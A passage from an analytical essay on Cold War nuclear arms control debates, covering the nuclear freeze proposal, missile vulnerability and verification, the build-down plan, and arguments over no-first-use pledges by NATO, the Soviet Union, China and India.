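The Commission found that the silos were vulnerable, but it didn't think the American deterrent as a whole was. A 1983 *New Yorker* commentary, *Notes and Comment*, therefore went too far in concluding that the Commission had solved the problem by finding, in effect, that it didn't exist. An account from the Belfer Center treats the Commission's report mainly as a political compromise over the MX, whereas earlier panels had looked for a technical answer to missile vulnerability.

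The government's later decisions also suggest that the window was less dangerous than Reagan had claimed. Zwart (2012) describes how a plan to deploy 200 MX missiles in survivable basing shrank to 50 in existing, vulnerable silos. The United States has kept its land-based missiles in silos ever since, and it's hard to find a crisis in the 1980s in which the Soviet Union gained anything by being able to destroy them. The case that a freeze would have trapped the United States in a dangerous position was therefore weak, at least for its long-range forces.

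### The weapons a freeze would have stopped

The strongest case for a freeze was about weapon accuracy. Forsberg's article *Bilateral nuclear-weapon freeze* argued that a freeze would prevent either side from gaining a new ability to destroy the other's forces. Such an ability would have pushed the threatened side towards firing its missiles as soon as its sensors reported an attack, so a false alarm could have started a war.

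A ban on missile tests would also have made a first strike harder to rely on. If an attacker aims two warheads at each of 1,047 silos, and each warhead has an independent 80 per cent chance of destroying its target, each silo has a 4 per cent chance of escaping both and about 42 survive. If years without tests cut the chance of destruction per warhead to 60 per cent, about 168 survive, four times as many. A country that only wants to retaliate against cities can tolerate that loss of reliability much more easily. But the decline would have been uneven, because the American missiles were older.

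Critics replied that a freeze would also have stopped weapons that made forces safer. These included people who accepted that the two sides were at parity, but who thought it unwise to lock both into forces with weak points. The new American weapons differed a great deal in this respect:

| Weapon | Would it protect American forces? | Would it threaten Soviet forces? |
|---|---|---|
| MX, with ten warheads | No, once it went into existing silos | Yes |
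| Midgetman, a small mobile missile with one warhead | Yes, if the government based it to survive attack | Less, because each missile carried one warhead |
| Trident II submarine missile | Yes, because its longer range let submarines hide in more of the ocean | Yes, because it was more accurate |
| B-1 bomber | Yes, against improving Soviet air defences | Slightly, since bombers take hours to arrive |

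The number of warheads on each missile affects what an attacker gains. An attacker aiming two warheads at each silo would use 200 to destroy 100 MX missiles carrying 1,000 warheads, but would destroy only 100 warheads if each missile carried one. The Scowcroft Commission recommended both the MX and a small single-warhead missile, which it hoped would make each target less valuable. The Heritage Foundation's *One Cheer for the Scowcroft Commission* (1983) welcomed the small missile as a great improvement to deterrence if it was hard to attack.

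The critics were right that a freeze would have blocked the Midgetman, but the United States never deployed it, and President George H. W. Bush cancelled it in 1992. The United States did deploy the MX and the Trident II, so on the American side a freeze would mostly have stopped weapons that threatened the Soviet Union, along with the extra range of the Trident II. A freeze would also have stopped the single-warhead missile that the Soviet Union began to deploy on mobile launchers in 1985. That missile was harder to destroy than one in a silo, so it probably made Soviet leaders less likely to fire early.

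Critics also worried that Forsberg's version left air defences and anti-submarine forces alone, so the Soviet Union could have improved them while the United States was unable to build better bombers and missiles to get past them. The Federation of American Scientists replied that the freeze would probably last about five years at first, as a "negotiator's pause" during which the two sides could agree on limits on these forces. Five years was too short for defences to change much. This answers the objection to a temporary freeze, but a permanent one would have needed restrictions on defences, which are harder to negotiate and check.

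A freeze would also have required the Soviet Union to stop a good deal. The Pentagon's *Soviet Military Power* listed new versions of the largest Soviet land-based missiles, a new submarine missile still in testing and continued production of the Backfire bomber. Heritage counted at least nineteen new or upgraded Soviet missiles since 1971, against three American ones, and concluded that the Soviet Union had been racing alone. If so, the United States had something to gain from a freeze. The Federation of American Scientists thought the Soviet Union was better placed to pull ahead if the existing limits collapsed.

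### Would Moscow still have had a reason to cut?

Edward Rowny, the chief American negotiator on strategic arms, said that freezing while the Soviet Union was ahead would remove its incentive to reduce to equal levels. Heritage gave two precedents. The Soviet Union had agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences when the United States had a more advanced system to give up, and in 1980 it had agreed to talk about medium-range missiles in Europe only after NATO decided to deploy its own. Reagan used the same argument for the MX in April 1983, saying that the Commission's proposals would add "solid incentives and credibility" to the talks (Reagan Library, 1983).

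Supporters thought this misunderstood the offer. One newspaper reader, whose letter the Federation of American Scientists cited, wrote that each side would offer a freeze in return for a freeze, and cuts in return for cuts. Critics of "bargaining chips" also said that building a weapon in order to trade it away wastes money and can make the trade harder, because the weapon gains supporters at home. Officials countered that congressional support for a freeze would show Moscow what Americans would settle for, while nobody could put similar pressure on the Soviet government.

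The talks on medium-range missiles are the best test of this dispute. In the early 1980s some 600 Soviet missiles of this class could reach America's allies, and the United States had nothing comparable in Europe. A freeze would have preserved this imbalance. Supporters said overall parity protected Europe anyway, but West Germans would have had to rely on American long-range missiles to answer weapons aimed at them.

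When the first American missiles arrived in late 1983, the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks, as supporters of the freeze had feared. But four years later the INF Treaty eliminated the missiles on both sides. Before the deployment, the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, had offered only to reduce his SS-20 missiles in Europe to 162, to match British and French forces, if the United States deployed none. The American missiles therefore probably helped to get a better agreement, although Gorbachev's arrival was probably more important. The argument that deployment helped is weaker for long-range weapons. The MX entered service in 1986, and the START I treaty came five years later, when the Soviet economy was failing and Soviet leaders had other reasons to cut.

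### Could either side have checked?

A freeze would have required the two sides to check much more than the launchers and bombers that the SALT agreements limited. Lowenthal and Freedman found that testing would be harder to monitor than deployment, and production harder still.

Deployment was the easiest part of a freeze to verify. Missile silos, submarines and bomber bases are large and take time to build. Mobile missiles were harder to count, but the Reagan administration regularly published the number of mobile SS-20 launchers, and was confident enough in its figures to accuse Moscow of breaking its own moratorium in Europe. But Heritage pointed out that satellites can't show whether a missile in its silo holds one warhead or a dozen, or whether new software has made it more accurate.

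Tests of complete missiles were also easy to detect. Early-warning satellites detected the launch, ground stations picked up the missile's radio signals, and radars in the North Pacific tracked its warheads. The Federation of American Scientists estimated that a new design needed 20 to 30 flights, so a country could hardly develop one unnoticed. Countries could test individual components in secret, but those tests gave much less confidence that the whole weapon would work. To monitor nuclear tests, American and Soviet negotiators had already agreed in the late 1970s on unmanned earthquake sensors on each other's territory and a system for requesting inspections.

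Production was the hardest part of a freeze to verify. A country might make missiles and store them, or build them close to their launch sites. Some Soviet silos were reusable, so they might be reloaded with hidden missiles, though experts disagreed about how quickly crews could do this. The Federation replied that satellites would soon detect any activity at a closed factory. American intelligence had already identified 134 final assembly plants for Soviet weapons of all kinds, and 49 plants that made missile equipment.

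Warheads were also difficult to monitor because they are small. The Federation thought that secretly replacing a closed warhead factory would take at least two or three years, which would give governments time to put all nuclear material under international safeguards. According to the National Academies, the Reagan administration would have had little confidence in a ban on making warheads even with very intrusive inspections. Some analysts who trusted the SALT treaties agreed that such a ban would be unusually hard to verify, and doubted that either government would accept the inspectors it required.

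Because so much depended on what inspectors might miss, the Federation also argued that undetected cheating would hardly matter. Each side could already deliver the equivalent of 400 one-megaton bombs after suffering a surprise attack, so a few extra weapons would make little difference. Cheating would also be risky. Harold Brown, defence secretary under President Carter, observed that American officials described anything below a 50 per cent chance of detection as "low confidence". But a Soviet planner, he said, might be deterred even by those odds, since discovery would restart the arms race and end other agreements.

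A country is also more likely to be caught if it has more stages to hide. If it has a 70 per cent chance of hiding each stage (production, testing and deployment), and the chances are independent, it has only a 34 per cent chance of hiding all three. This reasoning works well for a new type of missile, which needs all three stages, but less well for additional warheads of an existing design, which a country could make and leave in a bunker.

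The Soviet Union did cheat on other agreements. It built a radar at Krasnoyarsk that broke the 1972 treaty on missile defences, and American satellites found it in 1983. It also ran a large secret biological weapons programme after signing a convention that banned such weapons but had no inspections. Soviet leaders were willing to cheat when they thought they were unlikely to be caught, which is a good reason to doubt that fear of discovery alone would have protected a ban on warhead production.

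Later evidence also shows how large an error might have gone unnoticed. In 1993 the Russian atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, said that the Soviet stockpile had peaked at about 45,000 warheads, roughly 12,000 more than American estimates. The Federation was right that an error of this size did not stop deterrence from working. The United States still had thousands of warheads at sea, and extra Soviet warheads made American submarines no easier to find. People who believed in the window of vulnerability already thought the Soviet Union could destroy the silos without cheating.

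But if 12,000 extra warheads make as little difference as the Federation argued, there is less reason to stop building them. A better defence of the freeze is that it would have stopped improvements in accuracy, which required visible tests. The Federation's argument also holds only while arsenals are large. After deep cuts, a few hundred hidden warheads would matter much more, so the reductions that supporters wanted next would have needed stricter checks than the freeze.

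Moscow accepted intrusive inspections under the INF Treaty, which critics had assumed it would never do. It allowed American inspectors to stay permanently outside a Soviet missile factory. But no treaty between the two countries has ever verified a halt to warhead production, the part of the freeze that even sympathetic experts doubted.

### Ceilings, cuts first and the build-down

Many critics of a freeze preferred the SALT approach, which set ceilings but left room for new weapons. SALT I capped missile launchers at 1,710 for the United States and 2,348 for the Soviet Union, but it didn't cap warheads, and both sides put more of them on each missile. SALT II, signed in 1979, limited each side to 2,250 missile launchers and bombers, with lower limits on missiles with multiple warheads. It would have cut Soviet forces significantly and American ones very little.

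Supporters of SALT II said the Senate could approve it quickly, while a freeze might take years to negotiate. They also pointed out that SALT II required reductions and a freeze did not. Freeze campaigners answered that ceilings only manage the arms race, because each side puts its effort into whatever the treaty permits. The history of SALT I supports this argument. But the two governments mostly kept to SALT II for several years without ratifying it, while the freeze was never adopted.

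Reagan backed a rival resolution by Senators Henry Jackson and John Warner, which called for a freeze only at "equal and sharply reduced levels". Eugene Rostow, the head of his arms control agency, called this "unequal reductions to equal levels". For example, under Reagan's opening proposal for the strategic arms talks, each side would have kept about 5,000 warheads on 850 missiles, with no more than 2,500 of the warheads on land.

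On the Commission's figures, both countries would have had to cut their missile warheads by about 30 per cent, from roughly 7,000 each. But the Soviet Union would also have had to eliminate half of the warheads on its land-based missiles, its strongest force, while the United States was already below the limit for land-based warheads and could have added 350. Moscow unsurprisingly preferred to freeze first. Without a freeze, both sides could have kept building during the talks, which would have made the cuts larger and harder to agree on.

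The build-down proposal combined reductions with new weapons. In its first version, each side would have retired two old warheads for every new one it deployed. If the United States had deployed 100 MX missiles carrying a total of 1,000 warheads, it would have had to retire 2,000 old ones, reducing its total from 9,000 to 8,000. Moderate senators liked the plan because it allowed modernization without requiring the Soviet Union to rebuild its forces.

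The rule still had a serious weakness because it counted warheads and ignored what they could do. A country could have replaced 2,000 old, inaccurate warheads with 1,000 that could destroy silos, leaving its rival less safe despite the lower total. The rule also required as many old warheads to be retired for a new mobile Midgetman as for one new MX warhead. And a country that built nothing new would not have had to cut anything. The Senate never voted directly on the plan. In October 1983 it voted 84 to 13 against setting the amendment aside, on condition that the sponsors then withdraw it. By then Reagan had added a more detailed version to his negotiating position.

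### A halt that leaves the arsenals in place

The freeze also had critics who wanted to go further. By the estimates of the time, it would have left each side with 20,000 to 30,000 warheads, and people who wanted disarmament could reasonably ask why they should campaign for that. Some American Catholic bishops, for instance, condemned the threat to attack cities, which a freeze would have left in place. Reagan also said the freeze "doesn't go far enough", but for the opposite reason, as did senators who wanted reductions while new weapons went ahead.

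The campaign replied that cuts would follow. The Federation of American Scientists suggested that after a freeze, each side could retire an agreed share of its warheads every year, perhaps 5 or 7 per cent, and choose which ones to give up. At 7 per cent, an arsenal would halve in about ten years. This would have avoided much of the haggling over how to compare different weapons. But the freeze resolutions left reductions to later negotiations, so neither side would have had to start cutting. The National Academies reported the fear that Moscow might be satisfied with the frozen levels and refuse to go lower.

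Later events support part of the disarmers' case. Between 1987 and 1991 the two governments agreed to eliminate medium-range missiles and cut long-range ones without a freeze, so one wasn't necessary for reductions. But a freeze would not necessarily have obstructed them, since Gorbachev wanted reductions for reasons that a freeze would not have removed. It might also have spared both countries the cost of weapons that they soon began to dismantle. The American MX missile, which Congress had argued about for a decade, was retired by 2005.

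## What would a promise not to use nuclear weapons first achieve, and would anyone believe it?

A freeze would have limited the weapons the superpowers built but not changed their war plans. NATO's plans included using nuclear weapons first if its armies were losing a conventional war in Europe. Supporters of no-first-use wanted the alliance to promise never to do so, and to keep its nuclear weapons only to answer a nuclear attack.

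China made this promise in 1964, the Soviet Union in 1982 and India after its nuclear tests of 1998. Russia withdrew the Soviet promise in 1993. The United States has considered making one several times but has always decided against it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *‘No First Use’ and Nuclear Weapons*, China is now the only nuclear state whose promise is unconditional, and rivals have generally distrusted such promises.

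### What the promise rules out

No-first-use is broader than a ban on first strikes. A country that renounced only first strikes could still fire ten small warheads at an invading army, which no-first-use would forbid.

In a "sole purpose" declaration, a country states that it has nuclear weapons only to deter a nuclear attack and, if necessary, respond to one. Joe Biden supported such a declaration as a presidential candidate in 2020. Analysts disagree about how much sole purpose differs from no-first-use. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), which opposes both, called them very similar in content and intent, while Narang and Panda (2021), in *Sole Purpose Is Not No First Use*, treated them as different policies.

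The difference matters most when an enemy seems about to attack. A president who believed that North Korea was fuelling a nuclear missile might argue that destroying it with a nuclear weapon served the sole purpose of preventing a nuclear attack. No-first-use would rule out that argument. The table compares the main versions in three situations.

| Promise | Against an invading army | Against nuclear missiles about to be launched | After a chemical or biological attack |
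|---|---|---|---|
| No-first-use | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| India's version | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed, if the attack is a major one |
| Sole purpose | Forbidden | Disputed | Forbidden |
| Ban on first strikes only | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |

The United States has also said since 1978 that it won't use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear countries that comply with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which commits most of the world not to acquire nuclear weapons. That covers Brazil, for example, but not Russia or China, whereas a no-first-use promise would cover every country.

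### Why NATO threatened to go first

Soviet armies were stationed close to West Germany, while most American reinforcements would have had to cross the Atlantic. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why Bonn shudders over the new nuclear debate* reported in April 1982 that the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, had four times as many tanks as NATO. In 1952 the Western allies had promised each other much larger armies, but they never paid for them. Nuclear weapons were a cheaper way to make up the difference.

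Under the strategy of "flexible response", which NATO adopted in 1967, the alliance would first fight a Soviet invasion with conventional forces. If they failed, it could use nuclear weapons on the battlefield, and as a last resort the United States could attack the Soviet Union with long-range weapons. NATO was vague about when it would escalate because it wanted Soviet leaders to fear that a war in Germany would spread to their own cities.

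The threat to use nuclear weapons first mattered most to West Germany, which had renounced nuclear weapons in 1954 and would have been the first battlefield. It also protected West Berlin, which lay inside East Germany and which NATO could not defend with ordinary troops. France separately threatened a limited "prestrategic" strike on an invader, as a warning that its long-range weapons would come next.

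By the 1960s, however, the Soviet Union could destroy American cities in return. An American president would then have had to risk Chicago to save Hamburg, and Europeans wondered whether he would. Even a willing president would have faced a practical problem. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out in 1986 that military planners wanted to be able to use nuclear weapons quickly and flexibly, whereas political leaders wanted absolute control over them. NATO could ignore this conflict in peacetime, but it could not have done so during a Soviet invasion.

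Robert McNamara, defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, wrote in 1983 that he had privately advised Presidents Kennedy and Johnson never to use nuclear weapons first, and that he believed they had agreed. If he was right, NATO's central threat, to use them first, was a bluff for some years. The bluff may still have worked, since Soviet leaders didn't know about his advice.

### The argument in *Foreign Affairs*

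In April 1982 McNamara and three other former officials published "Nuclear Weapons and the Atlantic Alliance" in *Foreign Affairs*, asking NATO to reconsider its policy on first use. The other three were McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson; George Kennan, the diplomat who devised the policy of containing the Soviet Union; and Gerard Smith, who negotiated the SALT I agreement. They sent Reagan an advance copy, with a letter explaining that they were "urging study, not offering final judgment". Both are in *Nuclear Freeze/Nuclear Policy (3)* (2021), a folder of White House papers from the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library.

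They argued first that nobody had ever given a persuasive reason to expect a nuclear war to stay limited once it started, however small the first weapon. The only clear "firebreak" against general nuclear war was therefore the line between conventional fighting and any nuclear use. NATO planned to cross that line, and its threat to do so had become less believable as Soviet forces grew. They also wanted the alliance to strengthen its conventional forces so that it would need nuclear weapons only to deter nuclear attack.

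Under the proposal, West Germany would have kept its American nuclear protection, because the United States would still have promised to answer a nuclear attack on its ally. The proposal rejected a unilateral move to minimum deterrence, with a force of "a few tens or even hundreds of missiles", but it expected NATO to need fewer new weapons. If the alliance no longer had to prove that it could start and win a nuclear war at every level, it could stop trying to match each Soviet missile, and it would probably have no use for the neutron bomb, a weapon designed to kill tank crews with radiation.

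They also considered a weaker promise they called "no-early-first-use", which would have allowed the use of a few nuclear weapons as a last resort against final defeat. They decided against it because exceptions tend to become rules.

Their argument depended on NATO governments paying for better conventional defences. They were sure that the allies could afford these but less sure that the allies had the will, and admitted that "literally no one" knew how much would be enough. They thought the defences worth paying for even if spending had to grow faster than the 3 per cent a year that NATO had already set as a target and often missed.

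*The Naivete of Nuclear Rivalry*, an article in the Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, argued that the United States must give up first use because no dispute with the Soviet Union could be worth a nuclear war, and any nuclear use would probably lead to one. These premises show that using nuclear weapons first would be a disaster, but they do not answer NATO's case that *threatening* to use them prevented war. A threat can be useful even if carrying it out would be senseless.

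Four West Germans made that case in the next issue of *Foreign Affairs*: Karl Kaiser, a political scientist; Georg Leber, a Social Democrat and former defence minister; Alois Mertes, a Christian Democrat; and Franz-Joseph Schulze, a general who had commanded NATO's forces in central Europe. Mertes and Leber (1983) repeated their reasons in *A Letter from Germany to U.S. Bishops*, addressed to the American Catholic bishops, who were drafting a statement that also rejected first use. They argued that peace had held because the Soviet Union could not calculate the risk to its own existence. Under a no-first-use promise, they argued, even a complete Soviet conquest of Western Europe would have put neither Soviet nor American territory at risk. Stronger conventional forces would have increased Soviet losses in an invasion, but Soviet leaders could have estimated those losses and decided to accept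 them. Mertes and Leber also doubted that democracies would pay for such forces.

Schulze added a military objection. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine for *Restoring NATO's Flexible Response* (1983) that an army expecting nuclear attack has to spread out, so a Warsaw Pact freed from that fear could have massed its tanks for a breakthrough. He agreed with the Americans that NATO relied too much on early nuclear use and urgently needed better conventional forces, but he wanted those forces in addition to the nuclear threat.

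The Germans denied that their position was the less moral one. The UN Charter already forbade attacks with any weapon, they said, and a special ban on nuclear first use implied that a conventional invasion was less forbidden. They proposed that all countries renounce the first use of any weapon. This is a fair point about the law, but it doesn't settle what NATO should do after a country has broken that law.

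The German argument depended on how Soviet leaders would have read the promise. Suppose they had valued conquering West Germany at 1 and the destruction of their own country at −100. They would have gained from attacking only if they thought the chance of a nuclear response was below about 1 per cent, so even a doubtful threat could deter them. The promise would have been dangerous only if it had pushed their estimate below that level. Bundy and his co-authors conceded that no declaration could rule out nuclear use in a large war, and a Soviet leader who remembered that would still have been deterred.

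The Americans and the Germans both wanted to avoid nuclear war, but they disagreed about which part of the risk to reduce. Suppose the chance of a war in Europe over some period was 2 per cent and half of such wars would have become nuclear, a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war. If no-first-use had cut the share that became nuclear to a quarter, it would have reduced the chance of nuclear war as long as the chance of any war stayed below 4 per cent. The Americans thought better conventional defences would make war less likely, while the Germans feared war would become more likely. Even at 4 per cent, where the nuclear risk would have been unchanged, the Germans had more to lose because a conventional war would have been fought over their towns.

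The Reagan administration sided with them. Secretary of State Alexander Haig said no-first-use would be "tantamount to making Europe safe for conventional aggression", as The Press' *Kremlin N-arms pledge* (1982) reported. An unsigned draft rebuttal in the White House folder argued that the existing doctrine had helped to prevent war in central Europe for almost four decades. In a bracketed passage, its author wondered whether the four Americans' judgement was still scarred by the Vietnam War, which some of them had helped to run.

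Four decades of peace are weaker evidence than they seem, because several other things could explain them. At a 1982 panel reported by The Harvard Crimson, the political scientist Michael Nacht gave most of the credit to American military strength but also mentioned the division of Germany and the weakness of Japan. Historians working in Eastern European archives since 1990 have not found a Soviet decision to invade that the nuclear threat then stopped, but the threat may have kept Soviet leaders from ever considering an invasion.

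Other critics thought that the promise would have no effect. The historian Theodore Draper was sceptical of the proposal in The New York Review of Books. A reader replied there that it would be more than an empty gesture, because it would force NATO to abandon its strategy of stopping an invasion with battlefield nuclear weapons. This argument holds even if the Soviet Union didn't believe the promise, provided that NATO's generals changed their plans.

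### The American debate after the Cold War

NATO moved partway towards no-first-use in 1990, when it declared nuclear forces "weapons of last resort". The Warsaw Pact dissolved the next year, and by the mid-1990s Russia feared NATO's conventional strength, so the original reason for NATO's first-use threat had gone. In 1998 the German foreign minister, Joschka Fischer, suggested that NATO consider no-first-use, a marked change from Bonn's position in 1982. A 1999 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times noted that the United States, Britain and France opposed the idea, but urged NATO to discuss it anyway.

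American officials now wanted to keep the option for a different reason, to deter chemical and biological attacks. They called their policy "calculated ambiguity". Their favourite example was the Gulf War of 1991, when President George H. W. Bush warned Iraq of the "strongest possible response" if it used chemical or biological weapons, and Iraq used neither. According to the same Los Angeles Times article, memoirs by Bush and General Colin Powell later revealed that they had never intended to use nuclear weapons. Bush's warning had also covered the destruction of Kuwait's oil fields, which Iraq set on fire anyway. Iraq may have feared an American march on Baghdad more than a nuclear bomb.

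Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, argued in *The Case for No First Use* (2009) that the United States no longer needed to threaten first use, because its conventional forces could punish a chemical or biological attack severely enough. He also argued that a vague nuclear threat could trap a president, who might feel obliged to carry it out to protect American credibility, and that American policy made it easier for other governments to justify first-use policies of their own. The last point depends on other governments following American doctrine. India offers some support, because the exception for chemical and biological attacks that it added to its no-first-use pledge in 2003 resembled American policy. Pakistan's policy owes much more to India's larger army than to American doctrine.

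In *No First Use: The Next Step for U.S. Nuclear Policy* (2010), the defence analyst Michael Gerson argued that the US threat to use nuclear weapons first is either useless or dangerous. If enemies do not believe the threat, it adds nothing to the deterrence that US conventional forces provide. If they do believe it, they may fear a first strike in a crisis. They might then scatter their weapons, let local commanders launch them, or fire before they lose them.

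Gerson's argument assumes that a declaration can calm that fear. But a Chinese general who worries about a first strike counts American missiles, submarines and interceptors, all of which would remain after the promise. The "useless" half of the argument is also too simple, because a government can think a nuclear response very unlikely and still be deterred by it, as the example of the Soviet leaders showed.

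Barack Obama's administration considered changing the policy twice. In 2010 it said that it couldn't yet make deterring nuclear attack the sole purpose of American nuclear weapons, but would work towards conditions in which it could. In 2016 it considered no-first-use again, but the secretaries of state, defence and energy opposed it, and Japan, South Korea, France and Britain reportedly lobbied against it. When Joe Biden returned to the question as president, his administration reportedly sent its allies a questionnaire, and Britain, France, Germany, Japan and Australia gave overwhelmingly negative answers. His 2022 review kept sole purpose only as a goal.

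Dodge and Payne (2024), in *No First Use*, cite this record as evidence that merely raising the idea does harm. Each time Washington does so, allies worry about American protection and have to argue against the idea again. Dodge and Payne quote William Perry, a former defence secretary, who warned Congress in 2009 that allies who lose confidence in American deterrence "will have to provide their own nuclear weapons". They think an actual promise could break up alliances and set off a wave of proliferation.

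Dodge and Payne give strong evidence that allied governments dislike no-first-use, but their argument that this dislike would lead allies to build a bomb is weaker. They cite an Australian expert who recalled that Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and Australia had all "toyed with" nuclear programmes when they doubted American commitments. But the United States was threatening first use throughout those years. South Korea's programme of the early 1970s followed the withdrawal of an American army division, which suggests that troops mattered more than doctrine. South Korean polls have also shown about 70 per cent support for a national bomb while American policy has stayed the same. A no-first-use promise might still push an ally that already has doubts into building a bomb, but Dodge and Payne don't show how large that risk is.

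Narang and Panda observed that rivals care more about what the United States can do, while allies care a great deal about what it says, because their survival may depend on it. If so, a promise could frighten Japan without reassuring China. Many critics say it would also encourage China or Russia to attack. But a Chinese government that dismisses the promise as propaganda has little reason to take greater risks because of it, so it is hard to hold both views fully.

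### China, the Soviet Union and India

China announced its no-first-use policy on the day of its first nuclear test in October 1964 and has repeated it ever since. For decades its forces were consistent with that promise. China stored warheads apart from its missiles, so an enemy would probably have noticed preparations for a surprise attack. It also had too few weapons to disarm either superpower. Later it built conventional forces strong enough that it would be unlikely to need nuclear weapons in a regional war.

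Some American and Indian strategists doubt China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. China has never said clearly how it would treat a conventional attack that destroyed its nuclear missiles. In 2005 Zhu Chenghu, a Chinese general, told journalists that China would have to respond with nuclear weapons if the United States fired conventional missiles at Chinese territory. The government said this was his personal opinion. Chinese experts have debated whether the policy is still wise, and the recent growth of China's arsenal has given outsiders another reason to doubt the promise.

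In June 1982, two months after the article in *Foreign Affairs*, Leonid Brezhnev promised unilaterally that the Soviet Union would not use nuclear weapons first. It had repeatedly offered to make a joint declaration with the West before then. The US arms control agency suggested that he wanted to distract attention from Reagan's own proposals, which had been well received in Europe. On NATO's own estimates, the Soviet Union could have expected to win a conventional war, so it gave up little by renouncing first use, while NATO would have given up a great deal.

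NATO governments did not believe Brezhnev's 1982 no-first-use pledge, and evidence from Eastern Europe later seemed to vindicate them. The Council on Foreign Relations quotes a French diplomat who wrote in 1999 that Warsaw Pact records captured by Germany proved "beyond doubt" that the Pact planned to use nuclear and chemical weapons "at the onset of hostilities". He wrote that this was the plan even if NATO used only conventional weapons, and that it remained the plan after the pledge.

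Other records are harder to interpret. In 2005 Poland released the map of a 1979 exercise in which Warsaw Pact forces were to reach the Rhine within a week, after nuclear strikes on West German cities and military targets. In the scenario, NATO had already dropped nuclear weapons on Poland. Military staffs often write such scenarios so that the other side starts the war, and what they rehearse may differ from what political leaders would order. The documents are good evidence that Soviet forces could have broken the promise immediately and had practised the necessary operations, but weaker evidence that Brezhnev had decided to break it.

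Russia dropped the no-first-use promise in November 1993, when its economy had collapsed and its conventional forces were shrinking. Like NATO before it, Russia now relied on the option of using nuclear weapons first to make up for weaker conventional forces. Since November 2024 its doctrine has allowed nuclear use against a conventional attack that creates a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. The earlier wording required a threat to the existence of the state. Russia has kept a narrower commitment with China, reaffirmed in a 2001 treaty, that neither will use nuclear weapons first against the other.

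India's policy has changed less but has become less clear. A 1999 draft doctrine said that India "will not be the first to initiate a nuclear strike". The official 2003 summary kept the promise but reserved the right to answer a major biological or chemical attack with nuclear weapons. Officials usually repeat the promise without mentioning the exception.

Indian ministers have also cast doubt on the country's pledge. In November 2016 the defence minister, Manohar Parrikar, asked why India should bind itself to no-first-use, and his ministry said he was speaking personally. In August 2019 a later defence minister, Rajnath Singh, said at the Pokhran test site that the policy had held until then, but that "what happens in future depends on the circumstances". Shivshankar Menon, a former national security adviser, had already described a "gray area" in his book *Choices* (2016), writing that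 India might find it useful to strike first if it was certain that an enemy was about to launch.

Pakistan has never relied on India's promise. It reserves the right to use nuclear weapons first against India's larger conventional forces, and doesn't say exactly when it would. Asif Ali Zardari, then its president, spoke in favour of no-first-use in 2008, but Pakistan's policy did not change.

### When do rivals believe it?

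Most benefits of the promise depend on rivals believing it, but for a long time nobody had systematically compared what rivals thought. *When Actions Speak Louder Than Words* (Talmadge, Michelini and Narang, 2024) examines the Soviet, Chinese and Indian promises to find out. It starts from the theory of costly signals, which holds that a statement is informative only if a dishonest government would find it hard to make.

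Suppose China thinks a rival is equally likely to be sincere about never using nuclear weapons first or to be pretending. Every sincere government would make the promise, and so would 80 per cent of pretenders, because it requires no sacrifice. Hearing the promise should raise China's estimate that the rival is sincere from 50 to about 56 per cent. If the rival instead dismantled weapons that every sincere government but only 10 per cent of pretenders would give up, the estimate should rise to about 91 per cent.

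Talmadge, Michelini and Narang found that rivals believed no-first-use promises only when political relations were already fairly good or when the country making the promise had no military ability to use nuclear weapons first against them. According to an abstract of the work published by the University of Oslo, rivals judge the danger by these conditions whether or not anyone has made a formal promise. The Russian and Chinese commitment of 2001 fits this pattern, since it came after the two governments had settled most of their border disputes.

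The study covers only three countries, and records of what rival governments privately believed are incomplete, especially for India and Pakistan. Governments also tend to obscure their nuclear intentions, as the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) stresses, so analysts may misjudge them. But the three cases differ greatly in size, period and politics, and the study found the same conditions in each. Its findings cast serious doubt on Gerson's hope that an American promise would by itself make Chinese or Russian leaders less afraid of a first strike.

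The study is less damaging to the 1982 argument for no-first-use. Bundy and his co-authors thought the policy was valuable "first of all for the internal health of the Western Alliance". They expected it to change what NATO bought, what its officers practised and what its citizens feared. Those changes depend on NATO believing its own promise. The study's test concerns rivals, so it leaves open whether the changes would have followed.

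### Changes in forces that could back the words

If rivals judge forces more than words, a government that wants them to believe its promise has to change its forces. China's old practice of storing warheads separately from missiles is the clearest example. To strike first, China would have had to take the warheads out of storage, move them to the missile units and fit them. That takes hours or days, and satellites or spies might have noticed. A rival who saw nothing unusual could therefore be fairly confident that no attack was imminent.

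Storing warheads apart from their missiles makes a no-first-use promise more believable but somewhat weakens the second-strike force. Warheads concentrated in a few storage sites are easier for an enemy to destroy, and a country under attack may not have time to fit them to its missiles. Submarines on patrol must carry their warheads to be able to retaliate. A country that fears a first strike will therefore be reluctant to store its warheads separately. China faces this choice now that it keeps large numbers of missiles in silos, which are useful mainly if the missiles are ready to fire.

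Another step is to remove short-range nuclear weapons from the border. In the 1980s, an invading army would have overrun NATO's nuclear artillery units among the first, so commanders might have asked for permission to fire their nuclear shells early. In 1982 an international commission led by Olof Palme, a Swedish politician, proposed clearing battlefield nuclear weapons from a zone 150 kilometres wide on each side of the border between the two alliances. Mertes and Leber again objected that such withdrawals would make the risk easier for Moscow to calculate. The United States and Russia withdrew most of their short-range weapons after 1991, and the American army has had no nuclear artillery since. But bombers and long-range missiles can also hit an invading army, so removing battlefield weapons makes first use less likely but not impossible.

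Conventional strength also makes the promise more believable, because a country that can defend itself without nuclear weapons has less reason to break it. But the Soviet Union had that strength when Brezhnev made his promise, and NATO saw it as a reason to fear invasion. An army reassures a rival if it can hold its own territory but not seize anyone else's, and few armies are so specialised. NATO now faces part of the problem it had in 1982. In 2025 its members agreed to raise defence spending to 5 per cent of national income by 2035, including 3.5 per cent for core military needs. If they do, they will depend less on American nuclear weapons to stop a Russian attack.

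Congress could also make the promise law. In 2019 Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Adam Smith introduced a bill to forbid the United States from using nuclear weapons first. An earlier bill would have required Congress to declare war before a president could use them first. Neither passed. A law is harder to reverse than a speech, so it would be a stronger sign of commitment. But rivals might doubt that a president would obey it in an emergency, and some experts thought the earlier bill would have made little practical difference.

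### China's proposal for a treaty

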